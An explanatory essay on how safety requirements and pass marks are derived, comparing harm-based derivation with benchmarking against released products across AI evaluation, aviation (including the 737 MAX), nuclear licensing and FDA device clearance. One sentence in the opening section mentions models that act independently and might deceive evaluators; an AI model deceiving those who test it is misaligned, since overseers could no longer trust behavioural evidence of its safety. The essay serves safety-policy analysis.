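# Deriving Safety Requirements for AI and Certifying Systems Already Deployed

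## Two ways to arrive at a safety requirement

A safety requirement is a condition that any system of a given kind must satisfy for its risk to be tolerable, whatever its design. Engineers have long written such requirements for aircraft, reactors, railways and medical equipment, and AI developers and regulators now write comparable rules for AI models. There are two ways to derive a requirement. People can start from the harm to be prevented and work out what every system must do or must never do, or they can measure how systems already released behave and use the measurements to set a pass mark. Both methods produce a test with a numerical threshold, and readers can rarely tell from the number alone which method was used.

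A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses this definition of risk, in line with ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase. The water is the hazard, and the risk is the likelihood that someone will slip on it, combined with how badly they would be hurt.

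An *evaluation* is one or more tests that measure what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts benchmarks, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) as evaluations, and notes that people run them before and after release. A *test threshold* is the score on a particular evaluation that counts as passing or triggers some action. *Certification* is a decision that a particular system meets stated criteria. An outside body usually makes this decision, but the term can also cover a developer's own decision to release.

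### The forward chain and the backward chain

The forward chain starts with a harm. Someone decides how much risk of that harm is tolerable, works out a requirement that would keep any system within that risk, devises a test for the requirement and judges the system at hand. The usual tool for working out the requirement is the fault tree, described in course notes from Central Connecticut State University that follow Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*. The engineer puts the hazard at the root and looks for the system states that could produce it, joining them with "and" when several must occur together and "or" when one is enough. For a pump that delivers too much insulin, the branches might include a sensor that misreads blood sugar and software that miscalculates the dose. Each branch suggests something the pump must check or refuse to do. The University of York's *Defining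 safety requirements*, guidance for robots and autonomous systems, follows the same order. Engineers derive high-level requirements from an understanding of how hazards may arise, then refine them into detailed ones.

In practice, engineers go through the chain more than once. They try to eliminate the hazard, reduce its probability or severity where they cannot, and then decide whether to accept the remaining, or residual, risk. AI evaluators sometimes work in this order too. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) start the design of a dangerous-capability test with threat modelling, an account of who might do what damage with a model and how. They choose what to measure only after that.

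The backward chain starts with a released system, then moves to a measurable behaviour, a pass mark and a verdict. An assessor might give the leading products the same prompts, count the harmful answers, and set the pass mark at the best score, the average, or a fixed distance below the best. New systems then pass or fail against that mark. Nobody has to estimate how often a harmful answer causes an injury or decide how many injuries are too many, and the assessor knows from the start that at least one product can reach the best score.

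Both chains involve observing what a system does, but they differ in where the pass mark comes from. *What Is AI Safety* (2025) says that safety evaluation usually tries to draw conclusions about models from their behaviour in different settings. It adds that many researchers doubt whether such evidence can be enough for models that act more independently and might deceive. That doubt applies to a derived requirement as much as to a fitted one, since both have to be tested.

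A single test can also mix the two, with its list of hazards taken from analysis and its pass mark taken from products. It therefore helps to separate three questions that people bring to a safety test:

- Which hazards exist?
- How much risk is tolerable?
- Does this system meet the requirement?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The Connecticut notes point out that a reliable system can still be unsafe, because it can behave exactly as specified and cause an accident. Its makers have then correctly answered the question about meeting the requirement but wrongly answered the one about hazards. Tolerability is a different kind of question. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sets out how the regulator makes decisions, treats the boundary of tolerable risk as the product of long deliberation and negotiation, reflecting stakeholders' values and what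 is practicable.

Railway engineers keep these tasks separate in their written standards. *EN 50126-2:2017*, a European railway safety standard, covers methods for identifying safety requirements and dividing them among the parts of a system. It contains no numerical targets or rules for certifying products. Released systems might be good evidence on one of the three questions and poor evidence on another. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and AI each have a history that bears on this.

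### Three ways of fixing tolerable risk

The most direct way is to set an absolute limit, a level of risk that no system may exceed whatever its benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the limit in US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. HSE sets limits on an individual's yearly risk of death. It draws the line between tolerable and unacceptable at 1 in 1,000 for workers and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in society's wider interest. It regards a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable.

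HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper ones "rarely bite". Deaths in British construction in 1999/2000 ran at about 1 in 21,000 workers, far below the limit, because the limits were based on the activities that are hardest to control. An absolute limit can also be based on existing sites rather than first principles. For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE proposes that an event with 50 or more deaths is intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This criterion comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable. A limit that now applies to new sites is therefore based on a political judgement about old ones.

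A second approach requires the people responsible to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, without setting a number in advance. The phrase has a legal meaning in Britain. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and excused the owner only where these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, whereas spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is proportionate. The test deliberately favours safety, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth, as long as the excess is not gross.

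Most ALARP decisions involve no such calculation. Inspectors compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice, which HSE settles in discussion with employers, unions, suppliers and others. A new technology may have no established good practice of its own. The firm should then follow whatever good practice does apply, ask what more it could do, and weigh each further measure against the risk. HSE also says that a few firms' unusually high standards do not automatically bind the rest.

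The remaining approach comes from European transport and requires a new system to be, overall, at least as good as existing ones. Its French name is *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or GAMAB, and French law uses nearly the same phrase, with "equivalent" in place of "as good". According to STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, a decree of 9 May 2003 made this a duty for urban guided transport such as metros. France now also applies it to automated road vehicles. Because the requirement applies to the system overall, a weakness in one part can be offset by a strength in another or by stricter operating rules.

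STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), which explains the duty for automated road transport, acknowledges that the choice of reference system fixes the level of safety to be reached. The reference must have run for at least two years with a good record, and equivalence to a system with unsatisfactory safety does not count. Designers must also account for advances in good engineering practice since the reference system was designed. An applicable regulation or recognised technical standard takes priority over comparison with a reference system. For an innovation with no acceptable reference, the designer cannot work backward from a precedent and must instead work forward from a detailed risk analysis, which may set its own safety objectives.

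A single field can use several of these approaches. Global Railway Review describes European railways as using GAMAB comparisons, upper limits on the rate of dangerous technical failures, and ALARP. HSE also combines methods, setting a ceiling on the worst risks and a duty to keep reducing the risks below it. It argues that each criterion fails when applied alone. Fixed limits tend to rest on unrealistic worst cases, while weighing only costs and benefits puts no upper bound on risk. Always requiring state-of-the-art controls would, in HSE's example, make furniture manufacturers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

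### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a medical advice system handles 1,000,000 consultations a year. Some of its answers are dangerous errors, meaning advice that could injure a patient, and 1 in 100 of these does. The health authority tolerates 1 injury a year.

If the authority works forward from 1 injury a year, it can allow 100 dangerous errors in the year's 1,000,000 consultations, or 1 in 10,000. This requirement holds for any system that does this job at this scale. If the authority instead adopts the error rate of the best released product, which is 5 dangerous errors in 10,000 consultations, a system that just passes will make 500 dangerous errors a year and injure 5 people.

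A mark fitted to the best product could also be stricter than the authority's own tolerance demands. If that product erred only once in 50,000 consultations, the mark would permit 20 errors a year, or one injury in five years. The requirement derived from the tolerance also changes with the number of consultations. At 10,000,000 consultations a year, the same tolerance of 1 injury requires an error rate of 1 in 100,000, while a mark fitted to the best product's error rate stays the same.

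The derived figure is also no better than its inputs. One input is an estimate that 1 dangerous error in 100 causes an injury. If the true proportion is 1 in 20, a system that exactly meets the requirement will injure 5 people a year, as many as the fitted pass mark permitted under the original estimate.

### What it costs to check

Suppose the requirement of 1 in 10,000 stands, and a developer wants to show by testing that a system meets it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the arithmetic for surgeons reporting operations with no deaths. If *n* is above 30 and an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

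The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 consultations without a dangerous error. The looser requirement of 5 in 10,000 would need about 6,000. A clean run of 1,000 consultations leaves room for an error rate of 3 in 1,000, thirty times the stricter requirement.

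A single dangerous error during the run raises the number of consultations needed to about 47,000. A good system can also fail by bad luck. One that errs once in 100,000 consultations, ten times better than required, still has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 30,000.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of three hundred questions are not independent, because a system that gets one version wrong will probably get similar versions wrong too. Making the trials resemble real use is even harder. *Safe for Whom* (2025) reports that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses without the user, the interface or the purpose, and that benchmark scores often fail to predict how a deployed system performs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some faults may appear only in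 real use, including reliance on outdated information, which matters a good deal for a medical adviser. The invented system would complete 30,000 genuine consultations in about eleven days of service, but using those consultations as the trial would mean testing the system on patients.

Testing can only establish an upper bound on an error rate. According to the Connecticut notes, safety requirements often take the form "the system shall not", which no amount of testing can demonstrate, so the rest of the evidence comes from the development process.

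### Release decisions in place of certificates

An aircraft type needs a certificate from a public authority before it enters ordinary service. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have no equivalent certificate. Feakins and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of certifying them to a lack of regulations and standards. In other industries, they note, these create obligations from which engineers derive safety requirements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information available up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling risk at deployment. Most were also weaker in verification and compliance than in setting up institutions.

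The developer's own decision to release therefore usually takes the place of certification. Companies support that decision with evaluations, capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards), and estimates of how much risk a model adds to some baseline. Increasingly, they also use safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI tend to begin once the model exists and to infer its safety from a failure to find problems at deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many.

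## Risk targets for aircraft and nuclear reactors

Aviation and nuclear regulators publish numerical limits on risk and have recorded where the numbers came from. The one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic aircraft failures began with British officials certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later adopted it. The derivation is in an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that advises manufacturers on how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe.

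### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The British Civil Aviation Authority started from an estimate that a severe accident happened about once in every million hours of flight. It judged that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of those accidents. Concorde's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours.

That total was hard to use. An assessor would have had to find every catastrophic failure condition in the aircraft, meaning every state that one or more failures could bring about and that would kill several people, then calculate a probability for each and add them up. The authority considered this impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

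(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The first number describes the accident record of aircraft at the time. Concorde had no service record, so the officials fitted the target to the record of earlier aircraft. The FAA's account contains no separate judgement that one severe accident in a million hours was tolerable. In that respect, the derivation resembles the French duty to make a new transport system at least as safe as existing ones.

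The second number was a rough estimate. If the authority had put the share at 20%, the limit for each failure condition would, by the same reasoning, have been two occurrences in a billion hours.

The third number, 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, was a working assumption about a typical large aircraft, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident in a million hours, as many as all causes together in the original estimate. If it had only 10, the limit would be ten times stricter than needed to meet the required total. The Federation also reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas, although a small electric aircraft may have far fewer ways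 to fail catastrophically, or different ones.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would accumulate 90 million flight hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, which fits the FAA's description of such a failure as one not expected during the life of an aircraft type. A hundred conditions at the limit would produce about nine accidents. The FAA cautions that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and real designs may do much better than the limit on most conditions.

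The FAA adopted the British approach in a circular of 7 September 1982 and has kept the numbers since, because it considers the safety achieved in service by using them with engineering judgement to have remained acceptable. Regulators therefore used existing aircraft first as the starting point for the target and later to justify leaving it unchanged.

Manufacturers have to calculate an aircraft's probability of failure from the failure rates of its parts, because they cannot fly enough hours to verify the limit. By the rule of three, they would need about 3 billion flight hours without the failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per billion flight hours. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would take 1,000 years to fly that many.

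### From the limit to a requirement on a component

The calculation begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or malfunctioned, and classify each resulting failure condition by severity. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to happen. A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no probability limit.

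| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew too overloaded to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

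Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor failures. The FAA accepts that current airliners meet the figure by following common industry practice, so the standard for these failures comes from existing products.

For serious failures, engineers work down from the failure condition to the components that could cause it, often with a fault tree. Suppose two independent channels provide a function whose loss would be catastrophic, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of losing both on a one-hour flight is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. If each channel failed once in 10,000 hours, the chance would be 1 in 100 million, which is too high. The aircraft-level target therefore becomes a requirement on each channel.

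The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. If 1 in 1,000 channel failures has a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the function will fail about once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than permitted. The FAA therefore counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. No single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability. This rule came from the older fail-safe principle, under which designers assume that any one part will fail during a flight.

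Hidden failures need separate treatment because a backup may have been broken for weeks when the crew needs it. One accepted method is to multiply the failure rate by the longest time the fault can stay hidden, and keep the result at or below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

When manufacturers classify a failure, they may also take into account the pilots' ability to correct it, provided the crew can recognise and correct the failure without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The FAA does not think it feasible to assign a probability to pilot error. Once analysts judge that the crew will notice the warning and can manage the workload, they assume the crew will correct the failure.

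### The Boeing 737 MAX

This reliance on judgement led to two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. A Lion Air flight crashed about twelve minutes after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Both crashes involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down.

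The FAA chartered a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, with members from NASA, to review the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its report as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, a news account of the findings, MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification.

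Under the fail-safe principle, one false sensor reading must never be enough to cause a catastrophe. Boeing's design, in which MCAS relied on a single sensor, could satisfy that principle only if the safety assessment rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic. Such a rating assumes that the pilots will recognise the problem and correct it in time, because a nose-down command that nobody counters ends in a crash.

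Wrongly rating a catastrophic failure as hazardous permits it to happen 100 times as often, and rating it as major permits it to happen 10,000 times as often. Either error also lifts the ban on single failures. The FAA circular in force when the agency approved the aircraft in 2017 dated from 1988 and had no separate hazardous class, only an implied category of "severe major" failures.

The two flights also showed that the correction could be demanding. In its review, the FAA (2021) identified two safety issues in the design of MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, and a reset that caused it to repeat its command. Pilots who countered one nose-down movement could therefore face another. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned how well certification accounted for the effects of simultaneous alarms and surprise on pilots' ability to respond, and whether training prepared pilots for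 failures they had never encountered.

The regulator had little chance of catching the mistake from the paperwork. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reports that Boeing's technical description did not fully explain when MCAS would activate or how far it could push the nose down. The panel also found that too few FAA specialists worked on the project and that they knew too little about MCAS. The FAA had delegated some approvals to Boeing employees, and Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* describes evidence that Boeing put "undue pressures" on some of them.

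Boeing had also certified the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft type. Under the FAA's changed product rule, the requirements for such an aircraft depend on the original certification and the extent of the change. At a minimum, the manufacturer assesses how the change affects the existing safety assessment, and for a simple change it may only have to state that the old assessment still holds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the process had not adequately addressed cumulative effects, the integration of systems, or human factors. Each change can look small compared with the previous version, while together the changes give pilots a different aircraft to handle. Approval by comparison has the same weakness in medicine.

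The 737 Max crashes showed that a derived target does not protect against a hazard that the assessment has misclassified, but they did not show that one in a billion was the wrong number. According to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), the panel concluded that FAA certification requirements had not kept pace with increasingly complex aircraft systems. It called for improving the certification system but not replacing it entirely.

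Several of the later reforms concern the assumptions about pilots. In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, and the FAA's 2024 circular implements its instruction that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's review of post-accident recommendations (GAMA, 2023) covers twelve topics, including flight-crew assumptions, pilot response time and the changed product rule. Revision can be slow. An advisory working group recommended changes to the underlying safety rule in 2010, but the FAA did not amend it until August 2024, and it kept the one-in-a-billion figure.

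### Nuclear safety goals based on everyday risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose a different baseline. In its policy statement of 4 August 1986, it compared the risk from reactors with the other risks that people already face. The NRC (2026) summarises the principle as requiring that nuclear risks not add significantly to other risks in society.

Two numerical objectives put this into practice, in wording that the NRC still publishes:

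- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the first objective allows a reactor to add a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000,000. If cancer from other causes kills 1 person in 500 each year, the second objective allows the reactor to add 1 in 500,000. Among 500,000 people living near the plant, other causes would then lead to 1,000 cancer deaths a year, and the plant to no more than 1. Ordinary variation in the 1,000 would hide the additional death, so health records alone could not show whether the plant met that objective.

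This derivation does not use the performance of existing reactors, so the industry's safety record, good or bad, does not affect the objectives. The objectives do depend on the other risks people face. If road and workplace deaths fell by half, the risk permitted from a reactor would fall by half too. The choice of 0.1% is a judgement about what counts as a small addition, and others could reasonably have chosen a different fraction.

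Engineers apply the objectives to a plant using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different sequences of failures would occur and what harm they would do. Estimating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and where people live, so regulators also use intermediate measures of what happens at the plant itself. *Core damage frequency* is how often an accident would seriously damage the reactor's fuel. *Large early release frequency* is how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could get away.

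Multiplying probabilities links these measures to the goals. Suppose a reactor suffers core damage once in 10,000 years of operation, 1 in 10 of those accidents leads to a large early release, and such a release kills 1 in 20 of the people nearby. The yearly risk to a person there is then 1 in 2,000,000, the limit in the earlier example. A regulator who trusted the last two estimates could check only the frequency of core damage. If releases were twice as likely after core damage as estimated, the same core damage limit would permit twice the intended risk.

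The goals had less legal force than aviation's rule on catastrophic failures because they were in a policy statement, not a regulation. They mainly influenced how the NRC decided whether a proposed improvement to existing plants was worth requiring.

### Rules written for water-cooled reactors

The NRC wrote its binding rules, unlike its goals, around the reactors that companies were asking to build. Nearly all were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from solid fuel. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes two established routes to a licence. Part 50 of the NRC's regulations has separate steps for construction and operation, and Part 52 combines them. Both are mostly tailored to large light-water plants.

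A rule of this kind is a requirement already worked out for one design. In a light-water reactor, losing the cooling water can overheat and melt the fuel, so it makes sense to require equipment that keeps water over the core. Some molten-salt reactors dissolve their fuel in the liquid that carries the heat, so they have no solid core to keep under water. Their designers have to worry about leaks of radioactive salt instead. Applying the light-water requirement could force them to install useless equipment while leaving that hazard unaddressed.

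Even core damage frequency is hard to interpret for a molten-salt reactor, because its fuel is normally liquid, but the radiation dose to people outside the plant means the same thing as it does for a light-water reactor. Under the older rules, the developer of an unusual reactor could ask for exemptions, but had to argue for each one that a particular light-water rule did not apply. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that the new framework is meant to keep molten-salt and gas-cooled designs from needing numerous exemptions.

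### Limits on frequency and consequence in Part 53

Congress ordered the replacement in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, which directed the NRC to write a "technology-inclusive" framework that could apply to any kind of reactor. The NRC published its proposal in October 2024 and affirmed the final rule on 25 March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes that this was more than a year before the deadline at the end of 2027. The rule, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

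K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53 is voluntary and that developers can still use the older routes. NRC officials expect Part 53 to reduce review times to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying.

Every reactor design must limit the release of radioactive material. Engineers set the requirements for safety equipment using postulated accidents called *design-basis accidents*. For these accidents, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents* (2026), a person at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in any two-hour period after the release begins. The same dose limit applies at the outer edge of a larger low-population zone for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The NRC adds that 25 rem is a reference value for judging designs, not an acceptable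 emergency dose for the public.

The designer then works inward from the boundary. Keeping radioactive material inside may depend on removing heat, controlling the nuclear reaction or preventing certain chemical reactions. The designer identifies which of these functions the plant needs and chooses equipment to perform them, and must define what each safety-related feature has to achieve for the plant to stay within the dose limit. A light-water plant might need pumps to remove heat, while a gas-cooled plant could rely on the shape of its core, but both have to meet the same limit outside the plant.

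A second set of criteria covers a wider range of events, from those expected during the life of a plant to very unlikely combinations of equipment failures, human errors and earthquakes or other external hazards. Engineers usually estimate how often each sequence of events would occur and what radiation dose it would cause outside the plant. The permitted dose falls as the expected frequency rises, much as aviation permits minor failures more often than catastrophic ones.

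The NRC based the frequency categories partly on a method that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published in 2019. The Commission approved the method that December as a reasonable way to prepare applications for reactors not cooled by light water, and the NRC later endorsed it in guidance. The NRC could have rejected the method, but a group representing future applicants had supplied much of the structure.

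A plant with many sequences could pass a separate check on each one and still be too risky overall. British aviation officials dealt with the same problem by assuming at most 100 catastrophic conditions. Part 53 requires the developer to meet a performance objective for "comprehensive risk metrics", which cover the risk from the whole set of events.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) requires that objective to be "acceptable to" the NRC and to provide an appropriate level of safety, but the rule does not give a number. The 1986 goals are acceptable, though applicants can propose something else. Much of the decision about tolerable risk is therefore left to guidance and individual licence reviews.

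Part 53 also requires *defence in depth*, several layers of protection that compensate for errors in the analysis. For events beyond the design-basis accidents, the developer may not rely solely on one engineered feature, human action or operating programme, however robust it seems. This requirement applies even when the estimated risk is low, just as no single failure in an aircraft may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

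### Disputes over the new reactor rule

The NRC received 152 submissions on its proposal, divided them into 915 comments, and published its replies in March 2026. Several disputes concerned the missing number. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies, which is developing a reactor, wanted the NRC to delete the section on wider risks. He argued that it would make applicants study vast numbers of event combinations without telling them which frequencies mattered, and that it indirectly reintroduced the 1986 goals after the Commission had asked staff to remove them from earlier drafts. Kairos Power, another reactor developer, wanted the goals dropped for any plant that could show a dose below 1 rem at its boundary.

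Members of the public pushed in the opposite direction. Joseph Hunt asked the NRC to write the 1986 goals into the rule, arguing that human health should come before gains in efficiency. Tom Gurdziel asked for numbers defining acceptable risk. The NRC told both sides much the same thing, that the goals are one acceptable approach and applicants may propose another that provides an appropriate level of safety. That answers Kairos's complaint reasonably well, since the rule does not force the company to use the goals. It addresses Gurdziel's request much less well, because neither the public nor an applicant can learn from the rule how much total risk the NRC will accept.

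Romney Duffey, another commenter, made the more basic objection that the frequency categories were arbitrary and that nobody can verify very low frequencies outside human experience. The NRC replied that the categories drew on a well-established method that the Commission had already approved, but this does not answer his point about verification. By the rule of three, confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, and a new design starts with none. Defence in depth is a better response to this uncertainty because it allows for some estimates being wrong.

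One commenter suggested that a small panel of specialists judge each new type of reactor until it had 5 to 7 years of operating experience. The NRC agreed that first-of-a-kind designs would be hard to review, but thought early discussions with applicants, followed by inspections during construction and operation, could largely address the concern.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the rule was too strict or too lenient. Nuclear New York, a pro-nuclear group, considered it overly conservative, with arbitrary and complex requirements. An anonymous commenter feared that a "flexible" framework would make safety a secondary concern. The NRC replied to Nuclear New York that Part 53 provides a level of safety equivalent to the existing frameworks, and to the anonymous commenter that it was not reducing current safety requirements. Part 53 removes the assumption that every reactor resembles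 a light-water plant, but in both replies the NRC still used the level of safety established by the light-water rules as the baseline.

The Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that favours nuclear power, challenged the legal basis of the standard. The law requires "adequate protection" of public health, and the institute complained that the NRC had never defined that term. It argued that Congress had already provided a measure in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which refer to an "ample margin of safety", and that the NRC was demanding more. The NRC answered that Congress had explicitly authorised Part 53 and that none of the legal developments cited in the comments required a particular approach. It also said that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough.

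Some comments changed the text. The proposal would have required NRC approval for any modification that reduced a safety margin by a specified percentage. Duffey warned that a fixed threshold of 25% could discourage designers from claiming or building in generous margins. The NRC accepted that the threshold could cause problems and revised the criterion, leaving the matter to guidance.

Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and the NRC has since proposed further changes to licensing, safety oversight and reactor siting. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that also commented on Part 53, criticised a decision to phase out agency-led security inspections that include simulated terrorist attacks. It also accused the administration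 of increasingly interfering with the NRC's ability to set nuclear safety standards independently.

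## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

Most medical devices that US regulators review before sale are cleared because they resemble a device already on the market. The maker has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. This route is called 510(k), after a section of federal law. It has operated for fifty years, so researchers have been able to follow devices through many generations and see how some of them failed.

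### How the FDA clears a device

Until the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, the FDA generally did not review devices before they went on sale. The law sorted types of device into three classes by risk, with toothbrushes in class I, infusion pumps in class II and the most dangerous products in class III. Makers of class III devices were supposed to seek *premarket approval*, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

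Other makers only had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a device and show that it was equivalent to one on sale before the law. Regulators call the earlier device the *predicate*. A new device with no equivalent went into class III automatically. In 1990 Congress also allowed devices cleared after 1976 to serve as predicates, so a maker could claim equivalence to a device that had entered the market by comparison.

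The 1990 law also defined the test, which the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) sets out. In practice it has three steps:

1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
2. If it also has the same technological characteristics, the FDA can find it equivalent.
3. If its materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

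At the third step, the FDA may require clinical data if it thinks the data are necessary. A 1997 law required the agency to ask for only the "least burdensome" evidence when the technology is new. About 15% of the class II and III submissions that the FDA decided in 2005–2007 involved new technology. According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA found 99.5% of these devices equivalent to earlier ones. That rate could reflect lenient reviewers, or manufacturers who submit only devices they expect to pass.

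In 2011, about a third of all devices entering the US market came through 510(k), 67% were exempt from review, and about 1% had premarket approval. The exempt devices were mostly simple products. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, puts the 510(k) share at 98% of devices that need review. The share is similar for devices that use AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, and 1,553 of them (96.2%) came through 510(k).

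### What equivalence can establish

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises on health policy, whether the 510(k) route protected patients and promoted innovation. The institute's committee concluded that 510(k), with some exceptions, is not meant to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that no reform could make it do so while the standard remained equivalence to any previously cleared device.

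When the FDA classified the original devices after 1976, advisory panels considered the risks of each type of device and recommended a class for it. Neither the panels nor the FDA assessed the clinical safety of the individual products. A chain of comparisons could therefore show that a new device was as safe as an original one, but nobody had established how safe the original was.

Some chains have a better starting point because their first device went through premarket approval or another review of safety and effectiveness. But the committee found that most predicates were either devices from before the law or devices that had themselves been cleared by comparison.

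The committee saw no public-health crisis, and thought that long clinical use gave at least some confidence in the older products. But it found the data on devices in use too poor to show much about harm or lack of benefit. When monitoring is poor, a record without reported problems is weak evidence of safety. The committee recommended that the FDA collect better information and that Congress then replace the clearance route for class II devices.

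Since then, the FDA's changes have mostly been to its guidance. *The 510(k) Program* (2014) replaced a 1986 memorandum on how to judge equivalence. *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) deals with devices whose technology differs from the predicate's, and adds no new requirements. In a later draft, the FDA tried to clarify when makers need clinical data. The agency can reasonably say that makers now know better what reviewers want, but the legal test is still equivalence to a predicate, and only Congress can replace it.

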